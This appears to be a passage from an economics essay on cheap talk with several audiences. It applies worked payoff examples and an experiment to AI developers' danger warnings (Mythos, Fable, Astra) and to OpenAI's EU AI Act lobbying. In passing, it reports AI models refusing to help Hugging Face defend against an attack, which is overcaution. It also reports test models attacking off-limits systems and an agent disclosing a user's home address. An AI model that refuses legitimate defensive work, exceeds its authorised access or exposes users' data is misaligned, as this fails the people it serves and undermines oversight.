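Her example is an organiser looking for sponsors, which she illustrates partly with Hungarian policy on homelessness. Suppose the organiser knows whether his project will be a ban on begging in the inner city, a scheme to move people into shelters, or a job training programme. Sponsor A favours the ban, accepts shelters and would fight the training. Sponsor B favours the training, accepts shelters and would fight the ban. Suppose also that the organiser gains the following when a sponsor acts on the truth.

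| | Ban | Shelters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor A | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Sponsor B | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | −3 | 2 | −3 |

In private, he tells A about the ban if that is the plan, and is vague otherwise. A then prepares to support shelters, as long as she thinks they are likely enough. He does the same with B and the training, so each sponsor learns something true. In public, he would lose 3 by announcing either the ban or the training.

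He might still announce the shelters when they are the plan and be vague otherwise. Both sponsors would take a vague message to mean either the ban or the training. If A then prepared for the ban and B for the training, he would get 2 under either plan, and this would work. But if either sponsor prepared to fight the project she dislikes, he would sometimes do better by falsely announcing the shelters, so nobody could believe that announcement either.

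With two states, any informative private conversation reveals the state, so two such conversations have the same content. With three states, A can learn about the ban while B learns about the training. McLean proves that if both private conversations reveal the same state, a public statement can reveal it too.

However, her result depends on Farrell and Gibbons's convention that the sender gets zero whenever an audience takes the wrong action. The convention is harmless with two states because each state has only one wrong action. With three states, it means an organiser planning the training does not care whether A prepares for the ban or for shelters. If he even slightly preferred her to prepare for the ban, he would claim the ban was the plan, and A could no longer believe him in private.

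Adding states is not enough to produce mutual subversion either. Goltsman and Pavlov's model has infinitely many states, yet mutual subversion is impossible in it because if both biases are smaller than 0.25, so is their average. They note that it becomes possible when the sender can certify what she says, a case that Koessler (2008) and Ozmen (2004) have modelled.

### One disclosure, investors and a competitor

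These models are relevant to accounting, where both investors and competitors read a company's reports. Goltsman and Pavlov cite Newman and Sansing (1993) and Gigler (1994) on firms that disclose information about demand to both groups. They also cite Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) on a firm whose financing choice is visible to both the capital market and its competitors. That choice is a signal rather than cheap talk.

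The model with a scale shows why unverifiable disclosure to such readers is often vague. Disclosure becomes less precise the more the sender's bias toward one reader outweighs its opposite bias toward the other. Suppose a company knows the level of demand for its product. It would like investors to put in 0.3 more than they would choose, and a rival to commit 0.5 less. Neither would believe the company in private. In public the biases partly cancel, leaving an average of 0.1, so the company can credibly say only whether demand is above or below 0.7. If the rival's figure were 0.34, the average would be 0.02 and the company could distinguish five levels of demand. If it were 0.8, the average would be 0.25 and the public report would be uninformative.

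McLean gives a similar result for a firm with three possible states that faces investors and a potential rival. In public, a strong firm may be able to show that it is strong, while middling and weak firms make the same vague statement.

But vagueness can also be a choice. In another of her examples, an entrepreneur's business may be thriving, getting by, or close to bankruptcy. If they heard nothing, his associates would make a large deal with him and his aunt would send a large rescue donation. The deal is useful only if the business is thriving, and the donation only if it is failing. He could credibly admit in a newspaper that he was close to bankruptcy, but the associates would then drop the deal, and if he did not admit it, his aunt would not donate. He therefore prefers to say nothing.

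### In the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases on 48 Princeton students. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". The audience earned points by choosing the action that matched the toss. Everyone could see how many points each outcome was worth to each player. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, covering six games, and then 20 rounds in groups of three, covering five games. Each of these five combined two of the earlier games. The computer reassigned partners and roles at random before each round. Students earned between $24.80 and $33.20 for about an hour and a half.

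In the subversion game, for example, the sender earned 10 points if audience A chose correctly and 15 if audience B chose wrongly. In the game of one-sided discipline, the reward for A choosing correctly rose to 25 points. In mutual discipline, the sender had something to gain from misleading A about heads and B about tails, but more to gain from telling the truth in each case.

The table shows how often senders told the truth and how often audiences acted as if the message were true. The theory predicts 100 percent for both where honest talk is possible and 50 percent where it is not.

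| Case | Truth, alone with A | Truth, alone with B | Truth in public (predicted) | A believed, alone and then in public | B believed, alone and then in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% (100%) | 97%, 98% | 97%, 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% (100%) | 97%, 97% | 56%, 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% (50%) | 97%, 22% | 56%, 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% (100%) | 81%, 95% | 85%, 92% |
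| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% (50%) | 56%, 55% | 57%, 70% |

Adding an audience changed the senders' behaviour as predicted in all ten comparisons (five games, each compared with its two single-audience halves). Mutual discipline had the largest effect, with senders telling the truth about half the time in private and 94 percent of the time in public. With a single audience, senders were somewhat more honest than the theory predicts, telling the truth 60 percent of the time in games where it predicts 50 percent. Other single-audience experiments on cheap talk have found the same tendency.

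The audiences did worse. Battaglini and Makarov count eight of their ten comparisons as successes, but the comparisons test only whether behavior changed in the predicted direction, not by how much. In the subversion game, A was right to trust the sender less than in private. But A believed only 22 percent of the messages, although 80 percent were true, and would have done much better by believing them all.

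The clearest failure was in one-sided discipline, where B should have realised that the sender could not mislead B without misleading A, who was worth more to the sender. Messages in this game were true 92 percent of the time, but B believed 17 percent of them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that B looked only at the conflict with the sender and ignored A. That explanation is incomplete, because B believed 56 percent of messages when the conflict was the same but A was absent. B seems to have acted on the opposite of the message, which would make sense only if the sender were usually lying.

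These mistakes became rarer with practice, and declined fastest in games where an audience's relationship with the sender was misleading. For B, the extra error in such games shrank by about 0.02 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 0.4 over 20 rounds. But the students saw the true result of the toss after every round, while someone who reads a company's safety claim may wait years to learn whether it was true, or never learn.

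Other experiments suggest that these results are somewhat optimistic. Drugov, Hernán-González, Kujal and colleagues, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, also found that public talk disciplines senders, but much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, studied audiences that affect each other. Their sender was a firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential entrants. The messages were more truthful than predicted and the entrants learned from them, but entry was no more efficient than with no communication. Li and Peeters think the entrants may have been too cautious.

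### What applies to real firms

The most robust result is that a second audience can make a sender more or less truthful, depending on what the sender has at stake with each audience. This holds with two states, three states and a continuous scale. Students who played the sender also behaved this way, although they lied less than predicted under subversion. An analyst can reasonably use the result to ask what a company would lose with one audience by misleading another.

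Assuming that audiences will work this out for themselves is much less safe. The students could see the payoffs and still often misjudged the sender, whereas a regulator or customer has to guess at a company's payoffs. A company whose public statements are honest because investors are listening may therefore get little credit for that honesty from anyone else.

Farrell and Gibbons found that if a company can talk honestly with each of two audiences in private, it can also do so in public. This holds when both audiences care about the same quantity, such as the level of demand. It can fail when they care about different facts or when the company can prove some of its claims, and both situations are common. The benefits of mixing public and private talk are the least certain, because they are small in the worked example and depend on the company refusing to talk to people with whom it has no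 conflict.

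## One claim of danger heard by regulators, investors and customers

A frontier developer that calls its own model dangerous gives regulators a reason to restrict the model. Investors may take the same claim as a boast, because a model that can break into a bank's computers must be very capable. Whether either audience should believe the claim depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose with both.

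### A worked example

Suppose a developer knows from its own tests whether a new model is dangerous (state 1) or manageable (state 2). The regulator wants strict rules for a dangerous model and light rules for a manageable one. Investors take danger as a sign of power, so they are willing to pay a high price for shares if the model is dangerous and an ordinary price if it isn't. The developer's payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

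| | Model is dangerous (state 1) | Model is manageable (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator imposes strict rules | −2 | 0 |
| Regulator imposes light rules | 0 | 5 |
| Investors pay a high price | 3 | 0 |
| Investors pay an ordinary price | 0 | −4 |

In Farrell and Gibbons's notation, the developer's gains and losses are v = (−2, 5) when the regulator acts on the truth and w = (3, −4) when the investors do.

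The developer would call any model manageable when speaking privately to the regulator and dangerous when speaking privately to investors, so neither audience has reason to believe these claims.

If a developer with a dangerous model publicly admits the danger, it loses 2 with the regulator and gains 3 with investors, a net gain of 1. If a developer with a manageable model publicly says so, it gains 5 with the regulator and loses 4 with investors, also a net gain of 1. Lying brings 0 in either case, so both audiences can believe the public statement. This is a case of mutual discipline.

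### Why the stakes must change with the truth

Like the firm facing bond raters and a union, the developer loses its credibility if its stakes are the same in both states. If strict rules always lower its payoff by 2 and the investors' excitement always raises it by 3, then v = (−2, 2) and w = (3, −3). The public sums are 1 and −1, so it claims danger whether or not the danger is real. It can be honest in public only if the two amounts are exactly equal, in which case it doesn't care which claim it makes.

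For the developer to be honest in both states, the investors' premium has to be at least as large as the cost of strict rules when the model is dangerous, and no larger when the model is manageable. If the premium is about the same in both states, strict rules must cost the developer less when the danger is real. (A premium that was much larger for a dangerous model would also do, for example because a developer with a very capable model needs more money to run it.)

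Strict rules could cost the developer less if its model is dangerous, because the developer would also suffer from a catastrophe. Suppose compliance and delay cost 5 whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the rules also cut the chance of a serious accident by 6 percentage points, and an accident would cost the developer 50 in damages and lost business. The rules then save it 3 on average, so their net cost is 2, as in the table.

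How much the regulator can learn from the developer depends on the size of that liability. If an accident would cost the developer less than about 33, strict rules would cost it more than the 3 it gets from investors, and it would deny the danger. If an accident would cost it more than about 83, strict rules would save it more than they cost whenever the danger was real, and the regulator could believe it even in a private meeting. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer with assets worth 30 would treat any catastrophe as a loss of 30, and the regulator would learn nothing from its public warnings and reassurances.

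The developer may also lose less from strict rules if it would take the same precautions anyway. For example, a law that requires companies to delay dangerous models changes little for a company that has already decided to delay its own.

### When the developer would rather be vague

The developer in the example can talk honestly but may not want to. Suppose the regulator imposes strict rules only if it puts the chance of danger above 60 percent, because it considers needless strictness one and a half times as bad as missing a real danger. Investors pay the high price if they put the chance above 30 percent, because missing a powerful model is more than twice as bad for them as overpaying for an ordinary one. Both currently put the chance at 45 percent.

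If the developer reveals nothing, the regulator leaves it alone and investors fund it. The developer's payoff is then 3 if the model is dangerous and 5 if it is manageable, compared with 1 in either case if it tells the truth. It therefore prefers to reveal nothing in both cases. Before it knows the test results, its expected payoff from revealing nothing is 4.1, about four times its payoff from honesty.

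As in any coherent game, a developer stops benefiting from vagueness when both audiences would act as if the same state were true. If both put the chance of danger at 70 percent, for example, a developer with a manageable model would gain by saying that it is manageable. An accident that alarms the regulator can therefore make a developer more willing to speak clearly.

Anthropic and OpenAI both issued specific warnings about their own models in 2026, which this version of the example does not predict. Perhaps officials were already worried enough, or not yet worried at all. The warnings may also have brought benefits that the example leaves out, as critics had argued since at least 2025.

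### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company it is supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. He was answering an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

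If Sacks is right, strict rules are good for Anthropic because they hurt its competitors more. The regulator's numbers then change sign, for example to v = (2, −1). With w = (3, −4), the public sums are 5 and −5, so the developer claims danger whether or not the model is dangerous. Only the regulator had given the developer a reason to call a manageable model manageable, and under Sacks's account it no longer does.

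Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the Californian law Anthropic had supported, requires only the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

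The exemption is the better of these two arguments, because a law that spares small companies and binds Google and OpenAI as much as Anthropic is a poor way to shut out newcomers. The point about customers is weaker, since a company can want many startups that buy its models and few that build competing ones. Amodei did not show that supporting SB 53 put Anthropic at any disadvantage, and a duty to publish safety protocols adds little work for a company that already writes them.

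Amodei also said that Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese government control means giving up "significant short-term revenue". He gave no figure, and the policy is better evidence of Anthropic's view of China than of how dangerous its models are.

Other investors disagreed with Sacks, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who publicly took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks has a financial interest too, since venture capitalists make their money from startups.

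An official may not know whether Sacks is right. Suppose the regulator in the example thinks there is a probability q that the developer always claims danger, and a probability 1 − q that it is honest. A warning then raises the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger from 45 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55q). If q is 50 percent, the estimate becomes 62 percent, just enough for strict rules. If q is above about 55 percent, a warning no longer leads the regulator to impose them.

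Once the regulator stops reacting to warnings, even an honest developer has an incentive to exaggerate. If its model is manageable, it gets a payoff of 5 by claiming danger (light rules and a high share price) and 1 by telling the truth. A regulator's suspicion that warnings are marketing can therefore encourage developers to use them that way.

In April 2026, Sam Altman called Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model "clearly incredible marketing" and likened it to building a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He suggested that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. Altman runs a competing company, and its own conduct weakens his argument. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Scoop*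 (2026) had reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced hacking capabilities for a small set of partners.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. Anthropic offered it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

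Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published such a report without putting the model on sale. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make this model generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy models of the same class safely and at scale.

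Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model. It priced participants' usage at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, but promised up to $100 million in credits to cover it. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Altman's $100 million may refer to those credits, but in that case Anthropic was, at least at first, giving away the protection he compared to a shelter.

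The lost sales are hard to estimate. They would be small if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and free trials are an ordinary way to win large customers. On 9 June, two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. It also released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to the restricted group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version. Two months is a small sacrifice if the warning brought a lot of attention. But Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch it tested Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments and outside firms for thousands of hours in total, as a company would if the danger were real.

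The fact that others could check the warning is stronger evidence for it. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, could try the model on its own software. But a partner's endorsement is not entirely disinterested, because security companies sell more when people fear attacks.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

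Regulators were much slower to restrict the developers. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up tests of models' hacking abilities but did not compel companies to share anything about their latest models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he had cancelled a stricter version, saying that it could have hurt American competitiveness. An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had helped to secure a voluntary scheme with a 30-day window for testing before release. The order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The administration evidently took the danger seriously but still imposed few requirements, so by then the warning had done Anthropic little harm with regulators.

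Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and the suspension lasted 19 days. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

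In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It said that it had reviewed the technique, that the technique exposed only minor flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

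This message was very different from April's, and it came just when strict rules had become expensive. The two are consistent, however, because in April Anthropic described a model that it thought no safeguards could yet make fit for general release, and in June it described one with safeguards and a specific method of getting round them. An outsider could not easily tell how much of the change in tone came from the new safeguards and how much from the new audience.

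The suspension counts against the idea that Anthropic profits from strict regulation as such. The company objected to this action while repeating that government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Critics could reply that it just wants rules it can help write. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic offered more cooperation to get its models back, including early access for federal testers and dedicated research teams. It also proposed that the industry adopt a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it hoped would become the basis for rules binding everyone.

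### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, it said Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level. Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

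OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the test material, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so at least they could check that part of the claim.

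OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities at first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Everyone else would get a version that refuses much of the hacking work, although OpenAI intended to give more defenders access later.

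The cost to OpenAI was probably significant. Forlini reports that the company regards sales of AI for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue. It had also delayed the release by several weeks. But a spokesperson attributed the delay both to extra time spent on safety and to a general pause after July, when OpenAI models under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI might have needed to pause after the attack whatever it thought of Astra, so the delay is weaker evidence of its view of Astra than it would otherwise have been.

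OpenAI placed Astra one level above the models it had rated High since February. This is limited evidence that its ratings follow its test results, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, and a company that used danger as advertising would also make its warnings stronger each time.

The announcement also reassured readers. OpenAI separated the danger that attackers might misuse Astra from the danger that Astra might act without permission. It described Astra as a very powerful tool when discussing misuse, but called it its "most aligned model to date" when discussing unauthorised action, meaning the model that most closely follows what people want. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. These were OpenAI's own tests, and good behaviour in a simulation can't prove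 good behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI thus claimed danger where it implies power, and safety where danger would imply unreliability. These claims may all be true, but together they are also what a developer would most like its audiences to believe, so the parts that outsiders can check deserve most of the weight.

### Does danger sell?

The example assumes that investors pay more for a company with a dangerous model. Some evidence supports this, because investors took the Mythos announcement's statement about danger as news about capability. On 9 April, two days after the announcement, American software shares fell sharply, which Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) attributes to fears about the threat to traditional software firms.

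By contrast, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both early partners in the project, rose more than 70 percent between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. They had fallen earlier in the year, so part of this was a recovery, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies thought investors had become too optimistic.

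These are other companies' share prices. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so no market price shows how investors valued the warnings themselves. Bove reports that Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May, but the company was also growing very fast, so the effect of Mythos can't be isolated. The models' prices are similarly ambiguous. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the June models cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, but they also led many general tests of ability, so customers may have been paying for quality unrelated to hacking.

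Whether a warning also works as advertising probably depends more on the type of danger than on the amount. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's strength in security comes directly from its general ability to understand and modify complex software, so a warning about hacking is also a claim about programming, which many customers will pay for. Some dangers give customers no reason to buy. The New Republic describes a user of Meta's AI agent Muse who reportedly found that it had accepted a low offer for something he was selling online and then given the buyer his home address. A developer that only wanted to advertise would talk about hacking and keep quiet about mistakes like this one.

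### Customers

Customers hear the same statements as investors but have more to fear from a dangerous model, because they give it access to their own systems. A bank may be impressed by a model's ability to break into banks' systems but still hesitate to give it access to accounts. The bank wants to know that the model will do only what staff ask and that outsiders can't use it against the bank.

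Adding such customers to the example can destroy its honest equilibrium. Suppose the developer loses 2 if customers learn that a dangerous model is dangerous, and gains 2 if they learn that a manageable one is manageable. The public sums, which were 1 and 1, become −1 and 3. A developer with a dangerous model would then rather call it manageable, so regulators and investors can no longer believe the public statement. The more a developer depends on cautious customers, the harder it is for its audiences to learn from its warnings and reassurances.

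Buyers of security tools, however, want the power that frightens others. Developers have responded by selling two versions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Fable 5 to everyone else, and OpenAI planned something similar for Astra. This lets a developer truthfully tell the defenders that their version is powerful and the bank that its version is safe.

This works only if the safeguards hold, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos. The government's worry in June was that someone could bypass them.

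Safeguards also annoy the customers they are meant to reassure. Anthropic has said that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad, and that keeping customers' data for 30 days, which helps it study jailbreaks, carries "real costs for us with customers". OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Hugging Face had already had this problem during the July attack, when, according to Forlini, Anthropic's models refused to help it defend itself and it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

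These costs are better evidence of a developer's sincerity than its warnings, because a company that only wanted to sound responsible would have little reason to turn away paying customers. The evidence is imperfect, since a company may also tighten safeguards to satisfy a government that can switch its models off.

Customers also face the danger of suddenly losing access to a model. The order of 12 June arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic had to cut off the models abruptly. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect to carry on as before, because of new safeguards and changes to access. A business that had built its work around Fable had learned that a supplier with a model powerful enough to alarm the government might be less dependable than one with a weaker model.

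Customers can get some assurance from outside tests, because the developer does not choose the questions. The New Republic cites a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that actively tried to dissuade the user. Such tests cover only the behaviour that the testers thought of.

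### Where the example breaks down

The example treats danger and power as one fact, which is roughly right for hacking but wrong for careless mistakes. If they are separate facts, there are at least four states, because a model can be powerful or weak and safe or unsafe. An investor may then learn about one fact while a regulator learns about the other, and the simple sums are no longer enough to work out what each can believe.

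It also treats the government as one listener with a fixed threshold, but in 2026 the same administration warned banks about Mythos in April, chose a voluntary scheme on 2 June and shut the models down on 12 June. Officials also pass on what they hear about the danger, including to some of Anthropic's potential customers. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the April meeting as a private briefing of five bank chiefs about Mythos.

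The example's most serious weakness is that its audiences do not react to each other, whereas real investors care about what regulators do. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown hung over Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. If investors expect a public warning to bring strict rules, they will pay less for a dangerous model than if regulators had not heard the warning. Suppose this cuts the premium in the dangerous state from 3 to 1. The developer then loses 2 with the regulator by admitting the danger and gains only 1 with investors, so it prefers to deny the danger, and no audience can learn anything from its public statement.

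## Public calls for regulation and private lobbying on the EU AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI privately sent European officials seven pages of objections to the AI Act. Eight months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for stricter rules. The European Commission later released the private document under freedom-of-information rules, so outsiders can compare the two messages.

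### What OpenAI told officials

Under the AI Act, most duties depend on what an AI system is for. The EU bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and leaves most others alone. In 2022 lawmakers were arguing about general-purpose systems, which customers can use for almost anything. If these counted as high-risk, OpenAI would have to meet requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight for GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT.

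Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo quotes, they worried that "more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees described their precautions but did not say which rules they wanted.

OpenAI said so three months later in a white paper, which it sent to officials at the Commission and the Council, where national governments negotiate. In it, OpenAI praised the EU for taking on the task and agreed that AI needs oversight from outside the industry. It then asked for five things:

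- A draft clause exempted providers of general-purpose systems that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable steps against it.
- A draft in Parliament classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for a human's. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop this and rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content, which they could amend to cover measures such as watermarking.
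- Providers of high-risk systems had to repeat an official assessment after any substantial change. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that make a system safer, provided that companies reversed any that turned out to do harm. A footnote conceded that OpenAI itself might not need these assessments at all.
- OpenAI wanted the high-risk categories for education and employment to leave out minor uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.
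- It wanted the EU to be able to add high-risk uses quickly, and welcomed a proposal to let the Commission remove them too.

OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if employers rely on it as a primary input for hiring decisions, but its suggested wording was narrower, covering systems "intended to make" such decisions. Read literally, that wording could leave out a tool that ranks candidates for a manager who makes the choice.

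The private contacts continued after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 31 March 2023 the company showed the Commission ChatGPT's safety features and said that it could adjust the system to refuse requests about dangerous substances. Researchers had already shown that users could get round such refusals. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) reported four meetings with OpenAI that month, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. MEP Kim van Sparrentak recalled that OpenAI assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe but also asked for "flexibility".

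On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that a government agency license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to revoke the licences. Later that month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act, and that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

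### What the law required at each stage

Lawmakers rewrote the rules for general-purpose AI several times during this period. A Council of the EU paper describes the main disagreement between the Council and Parliament in 2023. The Council wanted the Commission to adjust the requirements for general-purpose systems later, while Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which such systems are built.

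| Date | Text | Treatment of systems such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules; duties depend on the use |
| April 2022 | Draft report by Parliament's committees | High-risk if people could mistake the text for a human's |
| June 2022 | Draft by the French presidency of the Council | Covered, with an exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses and have no reason to expect misuse |
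| Late 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements apply; the Commission settles the details later |
| March 2023 | Proposal by Parliament's lead negotiators | High-risk if they produce complex text without human oversight |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Not high-risk by default; providers of foundation models must assess risks, and generative ones must also disclose AI content and summarise their use of copyrighted material |
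| 2024 | Act as adopted | All general-purpose models need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; those with systemic risk also need testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

Perrigo's "final text" is Parliament's position of June 2023. Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and the Act the EU adopted in 2024 has a different structure.

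### Which requests lawmakers met

By June 2023, Parliament's position gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, dropped the clause on text that seems human-written, and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The adopted Act also lets the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, but it contains no general exemption for safety updates, and its duties for general-purpose models go well beyond the white paper.

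Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The June text did broadly match OpenAI's requests, but that doesn't show that lawmakers acted because OpenAI asked. The Czech presidency of the Council had proposed the power to remove uses in July 2022, before OpenAI wrote its paper, so on that point OpenAI was supporting an existing idea.

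Many others wanted the same things. In August, Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, criticised a Council proposal on general-purpose AI. In the same month as the white paper, the software trade association BSA and other industry groups published *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, which argued against including general-purpose AI. In October the US government told the EU that risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

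The order of events also weakens the case for a large effect. OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but it was Parliament that dropped the clause on text that seems human. In March 2023, six months after the paper, Parliament's negotiators proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Whatever changed their minds came later, and may have included OpenAI's meetings with MEPs. MEPs reported seven of these in 2023, but far more with Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce.

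### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

The white paper is eight months older than the public campaign, so OpenAI may have changed its position in between. OpenAI told Perrigo that the draft Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company had begun to speak publicly about the technology's growing capabilities. Lawmakers also changed their views, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised lawmakers. But OpenAI was still asking MEPs for flexibility in 2023. Altman, however, made his remark about leaving Europe in public, so anyone who had heard his call for licences could also hear that he disliked the European rules.

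The two proposals also differed in scope. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, and a licensing agency might well have ignored GPT-3, which was then three years old. But in its white paper, OpenAI worried that the law would capture "all our general purpose AI systems", and the exemption it proposed would also have covered the far more capable GPT-4, released in March 2023.

A better test would be OpenAI's private view of rules specifically for the most capable models. In October 2023, negotiators considered a top tier of models that independent auditors would check regularly, the closest the EU came to Altman's proposal. Papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, while Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models. None of the papers is from OpenAI.

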